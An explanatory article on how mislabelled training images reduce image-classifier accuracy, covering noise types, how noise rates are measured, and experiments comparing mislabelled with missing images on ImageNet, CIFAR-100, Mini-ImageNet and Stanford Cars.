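# How Mislabelled Training Images Reduce Classification Accuracy, and When Clean Labels Matter More Than More Data

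## What is label noise, and how is its effect on accuracy measured?

Label noise means wrong labels in the data a machine-learning model learns from. In image classification, a label is the name of a class, such as "dog" or "truck", that a person or program has attached to a picture. An image classifier gives a picture a score for every class on a fixed list and predicts the class with the highest score. Almost all image classifiers are now neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. They learn from a training set, a collection of labelled pictures. Wrong labels in the training set usually make the classifier less accurate on new pictures. The loss of accuracy depends on how many labels are wrong, what kind of mistakes they are, and how many correct labels remain.

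In each training step, the network scores a batch of images, a formula called the loss compares the scores with the labels, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the image's label. It is calculated the same way whether the label is right or wrong. Standard training means training with this loss and nothing added to resist wrong labels. Noise-robust training adds a procedure that down-weights, corrects or discards labels that look wrong.

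Researchers measure how good a classifier is by running it on a test set of pictures not used in training. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the highest-scoring class is the right one. Top-5 accuracy counts a picture as correct if the right class is among the five highest-scoring classes, so it is never lower than top-1 and often much higher. Top-5 accuracy is common in work on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training pictures in 1,000 classes, many of which look alike. "Accuracy" with no qualifier means top-1.

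Test labels have to be correct even when training labels are not. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, gives accuracy on clean, unseen examples as the typical measure. If a fifth of the test labels were wrong, a perfect classifier would score only 80%, because it would disagree with every wrong label. A worse classifier that had learned the annotators' habit of calling trucks automobiles would agree with some of those wrong labels, and so be marked correct for mistakes that would lower its score on a clean test set. Real test sets are not always clean. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) found that about 12% of the original labels in ImageNet's widely used validation set are incorrect.

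Accuracy also depends on when it is measured. Training goes through the dataset many times, and with noisy labels, accuracy on clean test images often rises and then falls as the network starts to fit the wrong labels of particular images (memorisation) instead of patterns shared across a class. Some papers therefore report peak accuracy, the highest value reached during training, and others report final accuracy, the value when training ends. Peak accuracy is somewhat flattering because knowing when to stop requires clean labels. People with a noisy dataset usually have only noisy validation labels to tune on, as Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) point out in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*.

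### The noise rate and the kinds of wrong label

The noise rate, written η, is the fraction of training images with a wrong label. If 10,000 of 50,000 labels are wrong, η is 20%. The noise rate doesn't show which classes are confused with which, so that information is recorded in a transition matrix. Its entry T<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that an image whose true class is i carries the label j. Each row sums to 1, and the diagonal entries are the probabilities of a correct label. When all classes are the same size, η is 1 minus the average of the diagonal entries.

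Here is an invented matrix for three classes of equal size, in which people often confuse dogs with cats but hardly ever take either for a fish:

| True class | Label "dog" | Label "cat" | Label "fish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Cat | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Fish | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The noise rate is 20%, the average of 30%, 30% and 0%. One can also measure the reverse probabilities, which are the chances of each true class given the label. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, distinguish these from the probabilities of each label given the true class, and call the matrix of reverse probabilities the confusion matrix. In the example, about 96% of the pictures labelled "fish" are fish, while only 71% of those labelled "dog" are dogs. An auditor who checks all the pictures labelled "dog" is measuring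 the confusion matrix.

Symmetric noise changes a label to each of the other classes with equal probability. In the transition matrix for K classes, every diagonal entry is 1 − η and every other entry is η/(K − 1), where η is the noise rate. A sharp photograph of a dog is as likely to be mislabelled "fish" as "cat". Hardly any human annotators make errors like this, but many experiments use symmetric noise because a few lines of code can add it to a well-labelled dataset at any chosen rate.

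With class-dependent noise, the chance of an error depends on a picture's true class but not on the particular picture. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of annotators who mistake trucks for automobiles because the pictures have low resolution. In pair noise, the purest form, all the errors for a class go to one other class. The matrix above is class-dependent because every dog picture has the same 28% chance of being labelled "cat", no matter how much the animal looks like a dog.

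With instance-dependent noise, the probability of an error depends on the image itself. An annotator might label a blurred, head-on view of a truck "automobile" but correctly label a crisp side view of another truck. Wei and colleagues found that paid annotators' mistakes follow this pattern.

Web noise comes from collecting pictures by search query and using the query as the label. A search for "ladybug" may return a child in a ladybug costume. *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) lists three ways these errors differ from symmetric ones. The mislabelled pictures look more like the correct ones, the errors depend on the individual picture, and the pictures often show things outside the class list. The transition matrix has no row for a child in a costume, so it describes web noise incompletely at best.

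### Replacement and dilution

Experimenters can put wrong labels into a training set in two ways, and the choice greatly affects the result. One way is replacement, in which they overwrite some of the labels in a clean set. The set stays the same size, so each added wrong label removes a correct one. Jiang and colleagues built a version of this for label noise from the web. They collected 212,588 images, mostly through image search, and had three to five people judge whether each label was right. They then swapped clean training images for wrongly labelled web images at ten fixed rates from 0% to 80%. This took about 800,000 judgements, which partly explains why controlled experiments with realistic noise are rare.

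In dilution, experimenters keep all the clean pictures and add examples with wrong labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added α randomly labelled examples for each clean one, where α is the dilution ratio. In their main experiments they reused the same pictures, showing each one once with its correct label and α times with a random label.

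Dilution and replacement can produce very different training sets at the same noise rate. CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset with 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. Dilution with α = 10 adds 500,000 random labels, of which about 50,000 are correct, so 450,000 of the 550,000 labels, or 82%, are wrong. Every picture still appears at least once with the right label. Replacement at the same 82% leaves only about 9,100 correctly labelled pictures, less than a fifth as many.

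The lucky hits are a source of confusion in their own right. In dilution with K classes, the share of randomly labelled examples is α/(1 + α), and a random label is wrong with probability (K − 1)/K, so that

η = (α/(1 + α)) · ((K − 1)/K).

With ten classes, η is 0.909 × 0.9, or about 82%, for α = 10, and 0.990 × 0.9, or about 89%, for α = 100. The second figure matches Rolnick and colleagues' count of 11 correct labels in every 101. In this design η cannot exceed 90% with ten classes, because a tenth of randomly drawn labels are correct by chance.

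| Dilution ratio α | η with 10 classes | η with 1,000 classes | Lead of the true label over any one wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 50% | 50 points |
| 5 | 75% | 83% | 17 points |
| 10 | 82% | 91% | 9 points |
| 20 | 86% | 95% | 5 points |
| 100 | 89% | 99% | 1 point |

The last column, 1/(1 + α) in percentage points, is the margin by which the true class remains the most frequent label for a picture. This margin keeps shrinking by large factors even when the noise rate barely rises. Between α = 10 and α = 100, the noise rate with ten classes rises by only 7 points, while the margin falls to about a ninth of what it was.

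The same ambiguity affects replacement experiments. Jiang and colleagues do not let a random label match the true class, so their stated rate is the actual share of wrong labels. They note that an influential earlier experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues allowed such matches. Recent papers still differ. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) flips a label to "any other class", whereas *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) describes symmetric noise as random assignment to "all possible classes". Read literally, the second definition means that a nominal rate of 50% makes only 45% of labels wrong when there are ten classes. The difference is negligible with a hundred classes but critical with two, where a nominal 50% could mean that either a quarter or half of the labels are wrong. A classifier can still learn if a quarter are wrong, but if half are wrong,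 the labels contain no information.

Noise rates from different papers therefore cannot be compared without knowing each paper's design, number of classes and rule for drawing false labels. Jiang and colleagues attribute seemingly contradictory findings to small differences of this sort. Their example is Rolnick and colleagues' result, which appears to conflict with the common view that networks trained on noisy labels perform poorly.

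### Where wrong labels come from, and how common they are

Careful labelling is slow and expensive, so the makers of large datasets look for cheaper sources, including search queries, the text around images on web pages, and paid non-experts on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. All of these sources produce some wrong labels. People can also corrupt labels deliberately. Some images are hard even for experts to label, and Zhang, Tian and Li mention chest X-rays whose labels come from ambiguously worded radiology reports. They also cite an estimate that roughly 5% of labels in real-world datasets are wrong. Most of the datasets that researchers use to study label noise have much higher error rates.

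| Training set | Pictures | Classes | Source of the labels | Estimated η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal-10N | 50,000 | 10 | 15 people sorting web pictures of look-alike animals | 8% |
| Food-101N | 310,000 | 101 | search keywords | 18–20% |
| WebVision | 2.4 million | 1,000 | Google and Flickr searches | about 20% |
| Clothing1M | 1 million | 14 | text on shopping sites | about 38% |

Recent papers give nearly the same estimates. Pickler and colleagues report 38.26% for Clothing1M and 18.51% for Food-101N, and *Variational Rectification Inference for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026) reports 38.46% for Clothing1M and 8% for Animal-10N. Wei and colleagues explain that such estimates come from a subset with verified labels. Later papers probably reuse the same subset or repeat the earlier figure, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

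When nobody has verified any labels, the noise rate can be estimated indirectly. One method, described by Song and colleagues, splits the noisy set in half, trains a network on one half and tests it on the other. Suppose the labels have symmetric noise at rate η across K classes, and the network's predictions reproduce that noise at the same rate. A prediction then matches its label with probability (1 − η)² + η²/(K − 1), because either both are correct or both give the same wrong class. For η = 20% and ten classes that is 64%, so an observed match rate of 64% suggests a noise rate of 20%. The estimate is too low if the network reproduces less of the noise than assumed. A network that always predicted the true class would match 80% of the labels, and the formula would then put η at only about 11%.

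Other AI models are a newer source of labels. A vision-language model, trained on pictures together with text, can pick the best-fitting class name for a picture without any training on that task. Cheap labels like these, and those from search queries or untrained annotators, are called weak labels, while labels that experts have checked are called gold labels. *Human-Corrected Labels Learning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used two vision-language models to label six well-known image sets. CLIP, a model from 2021, was wrong on 10% of the pictures in a set of food photographs, 24% in CIFAR-100 (the hundred-class counterpart of CIFAR-10) and 57% in a set of satellite images. The small, seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL was wrong on 35% to 61% of the pictures, depending on the set. Where the two models agreed, only 1% to 19% of the labels were wrong, but they agreed on just a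 quarter to two thirds of the pictures.

Mislabelling rates for medical images fall in the same range. Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, used BiomedCLIP, a model trained on figures and captions from biomedical papers. It mislabelled 28.3% of chest X-rays and 27.2% of tissue samples in a yes-or-no test for cancer, where random guessing would mislabel 50%. Keeping only the model's more confident answers on the tissue samples reduced the error to about 16% but discarded half of the images.

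These are fairly weak labellers by the standards of late 2026, so the figures are best read as the noise rate of cheap automatic labelling. Stronger models would probably do better. Volkov and colleagues report a case study with GPT-4o, which is more capable, though no longer new. When it disagreed with trained annotators on difficult ImageNet images, the annotators adopted its answer or added it to their own about half the time.

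Xu and colleagues point out that a fixed model's mistakes depend on what is in the image, so if two X-rays show the same ambiguous shadow, the model gets both wrong in the same way. Its errors are therefore not symmetric noise, whatever their rate.

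## Which costs more accuracy, a missing image or a mislabelled one?

A mislabelled image lowers accuracy more than a missing one. In a 2016 experiment using the same network for both tests, mislabelling about a third of the training images lowered accuracy roughly twice as much as removing a third of them. Mislabelling was also worse in later experiments with newer networks, usually by a wider margin.

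Mislabelling an image removes a correct example from the training set, as leaving the image out would, and also adds an incorrect one. The experiments below help to separate these two effects.

### The ImageNet experiment of 2016

Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016), in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, trained one network many times, changing one thing each time. Most changes were to the network's design, but they also varied the number of training images and the share of wrong labels. The network was a slimmed-down version of CaffeNet, which is a near copy of AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet competition. They shrank the images to 128 pixels on a side, which lowered accuracy by about 6 points but let a run finish within 24 hours on a single graphics card.

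For the size test, they drew random subsets from the 1.2 million training images and trained a new network on each. For the noise test, they kept all 1.2 million images but replaced some of the correct labels with wrong ones, with every wrong class equally likely (symmetric noise). Each wrong label stayed the same throughout training, so the network could memorise it.

| Training set | Top-1 accuracy | Points lost |
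|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million images, original labels | 47.1% | – |
| 800,000 images | 43.8% | 3.3 |
| 600,000 images | 42.5% | 4.6 |
| 400,000 images | 39.3% | 7.8 |
| 200,000 images | 30.5% | 16.6 |
| 1.2 million images, 5% of labels replaced | 45.8% | 1.3 |
| 1.2 million images, 10% replaced | 44.7% | 2.4 |
| 1.2 million images, 15% replaced | 43.7% | 3.4 |
| 1.2 million images, 32% replaced | 40.1% | 7.0 |

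Removing a third of the images lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, while mislabelling slightly less than a third lowered it by 7.0. The set with 32% of its labels replaced still had about 816,000 correct labels, slightly more than the clean set of 800,000 images, yet the network trained on it scored 3.7 points lower. Linear interpolation between the neighbouring results gives an accuracy of about 43.9% for a clean set of 816,000 images. On that estimate, 3.2 of the 7.0 points come from losing correct labels and 3.8 from training on the 384,000 wrong ones. Training on wrong labels also accounts for somewhat more than half of the loss at the lower noise rates.

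The size results also give the effective sample size of each noisy set, meaning the number of clean images that would produce the same accuracy. For example, with 10% of labels replaced, the network scored 44.7%. This is 27% of the way from the result for 800,000 clean images to the result for 1.2 million, or equivalent to about 910,000 clean images. The last two columns below are derived by straight-line interpolation from the accuracies reported by Mishkin and colleagues, who did not make this calculation themselves.

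| Labels replaced | Correct labels left | Clean set with equal accuracy | Clean images lost per wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.14 million | 1.04 million | 2.6 |
| 10% | 1.08 million | 0.91 million | 2.4 |
| 15% | 1.02 million | 0.78 million | 2.3 |
| 32% | 0.82 million | 0.45 million | 2.0 |

Each wrong label therefore reduced accuracy as much as removing two to two and a half randomly chosen images. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale lowers the equivalent clean-set sizes by at most 20,000 images. Mishkin and colleagues' own, rougher estimate is that 400,000 clean images perform on par with 1.2 million images of which 800,000 are correctly labelled. The noisy set gave 0.8 points higher accuracy, which is why interpolation gives 450,000 clean images.

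They advise that "cleanliness of the data is more important" than its size. Their results support this per image affected, since a mislabelled image lowers accuracy more than a missing one. But the full set with 10% of its labels replaced beat the clean set of 800,000 images by 0.9 points, and at 15% the two were practically level. The larger, noisier set was therefore the better choice unless more than about 15% of its labels were wrong.

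### Weaknesses of the 2016 result

The accuracies appear to come from single runs, and at least one is probably off by a few tenths of a point. Cutting the set from 800,000 to 600,000 images lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points, less per image than the previous cut, although each image should matter more as the set shrinks. Chance in training seems to add little variation, since networks that differed only modestly in batch size and learning rate mostly scored between 47.0% and 47.5%, but the random choice of images also adds some. These sources of error could not plausibly produce a gap of 3.7 points. The estimate of how many missing images would lower accuracy as much as 5% noise is much less certain, because a half-point error would change it by 60,000 images, as many as were mislabelled.

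The original labels weren't fully clean either. *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset* (2021) describes a procedure that changed 8.6% of the training labels, where several models agreed on a correction, and removed another 3.7% of the images. Nobody checked all these changes by hand, so they are only a rough guide to the true error rate. If 8% of the original labels were wrong, replacing 32% at random would have brought the total to about 37%. Both the random subsets and the full set contained the original errors, so these are unlikely to have affected the ordering. But because the experiment compared images with ImageNet's usual labels to images with deliberately false ones, a correctly labelled image may be worth slightly more than the table implies.

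A bigger concern is that the result may not carry over to other networks. CaffeNet was small and inaccurate by later standards, the label errors were purely random, and Mishkin and colleagues did not adjust the training to cope with them.

### Repetitions with newer networks

The closest repetition of the 2016 experiment is in *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025), which is about pruning, or deleting training images to reduce the computation needed for training. It tests random deletion as a baseline on both clean and noisy labels, which gives a full grid of dataset sizes and noise rates that the 2016 experiment lacked. The researchers trained ResNet-18, a 2015 network design still used for such tests, on CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise.

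| CIFAR-100 images kept | Clean labels | η = 20% | η = 30% | η = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (all) | 78.9% | 65.3% | 58.3% | 52.7% |
| 35,000 | 75.2% | 61.8% | 54.7% | 47.0% |
| 25,000 | 71.7% | 58.1% | 51.4% | 43.2% |
| 15,000 | 64.9% | 50.1% | 42.7% | 33.6% |
| 10,000 | 59.2% | 44.3% | 36.9% | 28.3% |
| 5,000 | 45.1% | 32.0% | 25.6% | 19.5% |

Removing 30% of the images lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, and mislabelling 30% lowered it by 20.7. The full set with a noise rate of 20% contained 40,000 correct labels but did about as well as 15,000 clean images. The gap between removing and mislabelling images is much wider than in 2016 when measured in points, but closer to the earlier result when measured in images. By the same kind of interpolation, each wrong label lowered accuracy as much as removing 3.4 images at a noise rate of 20%, 2.7 at 30% and 2.1 at 40%.

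Mislabelled images also did more harm than missing ones when images were scarce. Starting from 10,000 clean images, or 100 per class, removing half lowered accuracy by 14.1 points, while mislabelling just a fifth lowered it by 14.9. Removing images did more harm in this small set than in larger ones, but mislabelling a fifth lowered accuracy by 13 to 15 points at every size in the table.

Each network went through its dataset 200 times, so networks with fewer images also took fewer training steps, although smaller batches for the two smallest sets made up for some of this. If anything, the difference in steps makes missing images look more harmful than they are. The 200 passes also gave the networks plenty of time to memorise wrong labels, and stopping earlier would probably have reduced the accuracy lost to them.

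In the same paper, the researchers damaged 20% of the CIFAR-100 images with blur, fog, low resolution, blocked-out rectangles or random speckle, and left the labels alone. Accuracy was 75.5%, compared with about 76.4% (by interpolation) when 20% of the images were removed. Damaging a correctly labelled image therefore reduced accuracy only slightly more than removing it, whereas mislabelling an intact image reduced accuracy several times as much.

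For ImageNet, the results for mislabelled and missing images come from different papers. *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks* (2023) gives results for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, trained with a modern recipe and symmetric noise. Accuracy fell from 80.0% to 79.2%, 78.6%, 76.3% and 73.1% at noise rates of 5, 10, 20 and 30%. The pruning researchers trained the smaller ResNet-34 on random subsets. It scored 73.1% with every image, 72.2% with 30% removed, 70.3% with half removed and 66.7% with 70% removed. Mislabelling 30% of ImageNet lowered accuracy by 6.9 points in one experiment, and removing 30% lowered it by 0.9 in the other. Ten percent noise lowered accuracy about as much as removing a third of the images, and 30% noise about as much as removing 70%.

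These equivalents are rough because the networks and training recipes differed, but another experiment gave a similar result. In *Self-Adaptive Training* (2021), 40% noise on ImageNet lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 7.3 points and the deeper ResNet-101's by 8.0. ResNet-34 lost only 2.8 points when half of its images were removed. Noise-robust training, the paper's main subject, reduced the two losses to 5.3 and 4.7 points, which are still larger than 2.8, so the lack of any adjustment for noise in 2016 doesn't explain why mislabelled images lowered accuracy more than missing ones.

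*Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset* cites earlier work by Hernández-García and König in which removing half of ImageNet lowered accuracy by up to 12 to 15%, far more than the 4.6 points in the 2016 experiment or the 2.8 for ResNet-34. The accuracy lost by removing images evidently varies a lot with the network and how it is trained, which is a reason to give the CIFAR-100 grid more weight than comparisons across papers.

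### Why missing images can be cheap

A missing image reduces accuracy only slightly when the remaining images contain much the same information. In 2016, increasing a training set from 200,000 to 400,000 images added 8.8 points of accuracy, but increasing it from 800,000 to 1.2 million added only 3.3. Mishkin and colleagues mention similar results from face recognition, where one group cut its training set from 4.4 million to 1.5 million images and lost 1.74% accuracy. Another cut its set from 260 million to 2.6 million and lost 10%.

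Missing images reduce accuracy even less if someone chooses which ones to remove. The best method in *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* deleted 30% of ImageNet and reached 73.3% accuracy, marginally above the 73.1% for the full set. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) reports that another method, Dyn-Unc, can drop a quarter of ImageNet without loss of accuracy for a Swin Transformer, a newer kind of network. But in the ResNet-34 experiments, Dyn-Unc did worse than random deletion, which the researchers attributed to a short training run. Removing images also saves money, because training ResNet-50 on three quarters of ImageNet used a third less energy per pass, while a mislabelled image takes as much computing to train on as a correct one.

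### Turning mislabelled images into missing ones

Deleting the mislabelled images from a noisy training set and retraining is a more direct test. If a wrong label is worse than no image, accuracy should rise even though the set is smaller.

Deleting mislabelled images can raise accuracy, even though it leaves fewer images to train on. On CIFAR-100 with 20% label noise, deleting a fifth of the images at random lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 63.1%, but deleting the fifth with the lowest scores on a pruning measure raised it to 74.8%. Mislabelled images score low on this measure because, early in training, the probability the network gives their labels stays close to zero. Most of the deleted images were therefore mislabelled. Training on 40,000 clean images would be expected to give about 76.4%, so deletion undid most of the harm from the wrong labels, and the remaining loss came mainly from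 having fewer correctly labelled images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, deleting a fifth of the images in the same way raised accuracy from 42.2% to 48.2%.

These errors were still random. *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (2023) instead used "confidence-based" errors and retrained CLIP, a vision-language model, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Deleting images flagged by an automatic detector improved accuracy at almost every noise level, with the largest gains at 30 to 40%. The one clear exception was CIFAR-10 at 60% noise when only the model's final layer was retrained.

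*Confident Learning* (2019) studied the label errors already in ImageNet instead of adding new ones. Deleting images whose original labels looked wrong raised a ResNet's accuracy on the validation set. But the methods used to detect label errors are imperfect, and they also discard some difficult images that are correctly labelled. According to *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset*, the same research group reported that the small ResNet-18 lost accuracy after they deleted 15% of the training set.

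### Cases where the difference is small

Moderate label noise may reduce accuracy only slightly when the task is easy and data is plentiful. In *Training Convolutional Networks with Noisy Labels*, Sukhbaatar, Bruna and colleagues (2014) varied both the size and the noise rate of a dataset of about 600,000 house-number digits photographed from the street. The accuracy of an ordinary three-layer network did not fall badly until noise exceeded 30%.

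He, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *From Data Quality to Model Quality*, compared several defects on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and judged label errors the most harmful. On CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped sharply only when fewer than 10,000 of the 50,000 images remained, whereas they considered more than 20% wrong labels intolerable. They set that threshold because final accuracy stayed below its early peak, but it is too strict. The CIFAR-100 network above still scored 52.7% with 40% of its labels wrong, where guessing would score 1%.

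They also found that deleting every picture of one class reduced accuracy by roughly as much as relabelling them all as another class. In both cases the network never sees a correct example of the missing class, so it gets almost every test picture of that class wrong. With ten equal classes, that alone is about a tenth of all test pictures, which leaves fewer correct answers for the false labels to turn into errors.

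## How far does accuracy fall as the share of wrong labels rises?

Accuracy falls roughly in proportion to the share of wrong labels when a network is trained from scratch, the errors are symmetric and training runs to the end. With 40% of the labels wrong, such a network typically reaches about 60% of the accuracy it would have reached with clean labels. Under other conditions, accuracy can stay nearly flat as the share of wrong labels rises, or drop suddenly at a moderate share. The pattern depends on when training stops, whether the network was pretrained on other images, the kind of label errors, and the number of images per class.

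### Ten noise rates on two datasets

The most complete set of curves comes from Jiang and colleagues, who tested symmetric noise on two datasets at the same ten noise rates as their web noise. Mini-ImageNet has 100 ImageNet classes, such as ladybugs and hot dogs, with 500 or 600 small training pictures per class. Stanford Cars has 196 fine-grained (closely similar) classes, each a particular make, model and year of car, with only about 42 training pictures per class.

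To find realistic errors, the researchers searched Google Images using each class name with a broader category, and using every training picture to find similar ones. The text searches supplied 82% of the web images in the finished benchmark. After a program removed near-copies of test pictures, three to five workers judged each image's label, and the majority decided. The workers disagreed on only 11% of the images. This process produced 54,400 wrongly labelled images for Mini-ImageNet and 12,629 for Stanford Cars.

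In the web version, a photograph of a fly might replace one of a ladybug, whereas in the symmetric version the ladybug photograph stays and only its label changes. The web errors on Stanford Cars often involve cars that look alike. Jiang and Yang (2020) mention in *Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels*, a plain-language account of the study, that people confuse a Honda Civic with a Honda Accord more often from the side than from the front.

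The researchers trained Inception-ResNet-v2, a network with 54 million parameters, in two ways. In one set of runs they trained it from scratch, starting with random parameters. In the other they fine-tuned it, taking a network that had already been trained on ImageNet (known as pretraining) and continuing to train it on the new dataset. Training from scratch lasted up to 200 passes through Mini-ImageNet or 300 through Stanford Cars, and fine-tuning lasted up to half as many. The tables give peak accuracy followed by final accuracy, in percent, under standard training.

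| Mini-ImageNet: noise rate | Fine-tuned, symmetric | Fine-tuned, web | From scratch, symmetric | From scratch, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.1 / 83.3 | 84.7 / 82.6 | 73.1 / 72.8 | 70.9 / 68.5 |
| 5% | 84.5 / 82.0 | 84.6 / 80.0 | 70.9 / 70.7 | 70.9 / 66.6 |
| 10% | 83.9 / 77.8 | 83.9 / 78.1 | 69.0 / 63.9 | 70.8 / 63.9 |
| 15% | 83.6 / 75.8 | 82.3 / 77.4 | 67.1 / 60.7 | 69.8 / 62.2 |
| 20% | 83.5 / 74.0 | 82.9 / 76.1 | 63.0 / 58.0 | 68.3 / 60.3 |
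| 30% | 82.9 / 66.6 | 82.0 / 74.6 | 59.9 / 50.7 | 66.1 / 56.5 |
| 40% | 81.6 / 61.0 | 80.7 / 74.0 | 56.9 / 43.5 | 64.5 / 54.7 |
| 50% | 80.9 / 50.5 | 80.3 / 72.9 | 52.9 / 36.4 | 60.9 / 51.7 |
| 60% | 80.5 / 40.9 | 78.6 / 70.3 | 44.6 / 26.0 | 57.6 / 49.0 |
| 80% | 76.1 / 19.7 | 76.3 / 64.6 | 25.9 / 14.0 | 48.8 / 39.8 |

| Stanford Cars: noise rate | Fine-tuned, symmetric | Fine-tuned, web | From scratch, symmetric | From scratch, web |
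|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.2 / 90.6 | 91.0 / 90.7 | 90.5 / 89.9 | 90.8 / 90.8 |
| 5% | 88.8 / 87.7 | 90.3 / 90.1 | 86.7 / 86.3 | 89.2 / 89.2 |
| 10% | 86.4 / 84.6 | 89.2 / 88.5 | 82.4 / 81.7 | 88.3 / 88.3 |
| 15% | 83.6 / 81.7 | 88.1 / 87.5 | 78.3 / 77.9 | 86.3 / 86.3 |
| 20% | 81.3 / 78.2 | 86.9 / 86.2 | 69.9 / 69.0 | 84.9 / 84.7 |
| 30% | 76.7 / 68.2 | 85.0 / 84.3 | 62.7 / 62.6 | 80.4 / 80.2 |
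| 40% | 69.3 / 56.8 | 82.2 / 81.4 | 40.4 / 37.2 | 77.4 / 76.9 |
| 50% | 58.8 / 44.1 | 78.4 / 76.7 | 14.6 / 14.0 | 70.6 / 70.3 |
| 60% | 47.5 / 32.8 | 73.2 / 71.4 | 9.1 / 6.8 | 66.2 / 66.2 |
| 80% | 16.1 / 10.8 | 60.0 / 57.7 | 3.1 / 1.3 | 43.3 / 43.0 |

(The paper's appendix captions both sets of Stanford Cars results "trained from scratch", but the averages in its main text show that the better set comes from fine-tuning.)

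Each figure appears to come from a single run, so small differences mean little. For example, the fine-tuned network's peak accuracy on Mini-ImageNet with web noise was higher at a noise rate of 20% than at 15%. The symmetric version of Mini-ImageNet has 60,000 pictures and the web version has 50,000, because a few classes had too few wrongly labelled web images. This probably explains why the accuracy of networks trained from scratch differs by a few points between the versions even at a noise rate of zero.

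### When training stops

On Mini-ImageNet with symmetric noise, the fine-tuned network's peak accuracy fell by only 9 points as the noise rate rose from 0 to 80%, while its final accuracy in the same runs fell by almost 64. At 40% noise, stopping training at the peak would have left accuracy 20.6 points higher. The network evidently learned to recognise the classes first and memorised the wrong labels later.

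The flat peak curve understates the harm that label noise usually does. Mini-ImageNet consists of ImageNet classes, so the pretrained network had already learned them from mostly correct labels and had to do little more than match them to the new list. Stanford Cars is a fairer test because ImageNet has broad classes such as sports cars but does not separate makes and model years. On Stanford Cars, the fine-tuned network's peak accuracy fell from 91.2% to 69.3% at 40% symmetric noise and to 47.5% at 60%.

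Stopping early helped much less with web noise. On Stanford Cars, the fine-tuned network's peak accuracy was never more than 2.3 points above its final accuracy. Jiang and colleagues conclude that, at least for fine-grained classes, networks may not learn general patterns first when the errors come from the web, so early stopping may help little. But the dataset seems to matter as much as the kind of error. When the network was trained from scratch on Stanford Cars, the gap was at most 3.2 points even with symmetric noise. On Mini-ImageNet with 40% web noise, stopping at the peak would still have made accuracy 6.7 points higher with fine-tuning and 9.8 points higher with training from scratch.

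### Symmetric noise and web noise

In most of these runs, web noise reduced accuracy much less than symmetric noise at the same rate. With 80% of the Mini-ImageNet labels wrong, the fine-tuned network ended at 64.6% accuracy with web noise and 19.7% with symmetric noise. Jiang and Yang illustrate the difference with Stanford Cars at a 60% noise rate, where the network trained from scratch reached 66% with web noise and 9% with symmetric noise.

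That example is the most extreme in the study. In contrast, the fine-tuned network's peak accuracy on Mini-ImageNet was slightly lower with web noise than with symmetric noise at every noise rate from 15 to 60%. At a rate of 10%, final accuracy on the same dataset was almost equal for the two kinds of noise, although the symmetric set was a fifth larger. Web noise is most clearly less harmful than symmetric noise when many labels are wrong and the network either has no pretraining or trains long enough to memorise the wrong labels.

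The researchers suggest that web errors do less harm because the wrong pictures resemble the right ones. For example, a fly labelled "ladybug" is still a small insect on a leaf. Another likely reason is that many wrong web images show things outside the class list. A fly labelled "ladybug" mostly affects how the network treats flies, and the test set has none. Symmetric noise can label a real ladybug "hot dog", which teaches the network something false about the kind of picture it will be tested on. The researchers did not separate these two explanations.

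The researchers did rule out another explanation, that the web images differed in style from the original pictures and were therefore easy for the network to tell apart. They built one version in which all the pictures, correctly and wrongly labelled, came from the web, and another without the images found by submitting pictures as queries. They then compared the standard deviation of final accuracy across the ten noise rates. For Stanford Cars trained from scratch, it was 35 points with symmetric noise and between 10 and 15 points in all three web versions. For Mini-ImageNet, it was about 20 points with symmetric noise and between 7 and 9 in the web versions.

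### Steady decline and sudden collapse

A simple formula describes many of the final accuracies with symmetric noise. Suppose a network makes the same share of errors on new pictures as its training labels contain. It will then be right on a fraction 1 − η of the pictures that it would have recognised after clean training, so that

final accuracy ≈ (1 − η) × accuracy with clean labels.

For the network trained from scratch on Mini-ImageNet, the formula gives accuracies of 58.2, 43.7, 29.1 and 14.6% at noise rates of 20, 40, 60 and 80%. The measured accuracies are 58.0, 43.5, 26.0 and 14.0%. None of the papers discussed here proposes the formula, which serves only as a baseline for judging whether a curve is mild or severe. The fine-tuned network stayed above the formula's values, scoring 61.0% at a noise rate of 40%, compared with 50.0% from the formula. The much smaller network in the 2016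 ImageNet experiment also scored above the formula, with 40.1% compared with 32.0% when 32% of its labels were replaced.

When a network was trained from scratch on Stanford Cars with symmetric noise, peak accuracy fell sharply once the noise rate passed 30%. It was 62.7% at 30%, 40.4% at 40% and 14.6% at 50%, where the formula would give 45%. At 80%, accuracy was 3.1%, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

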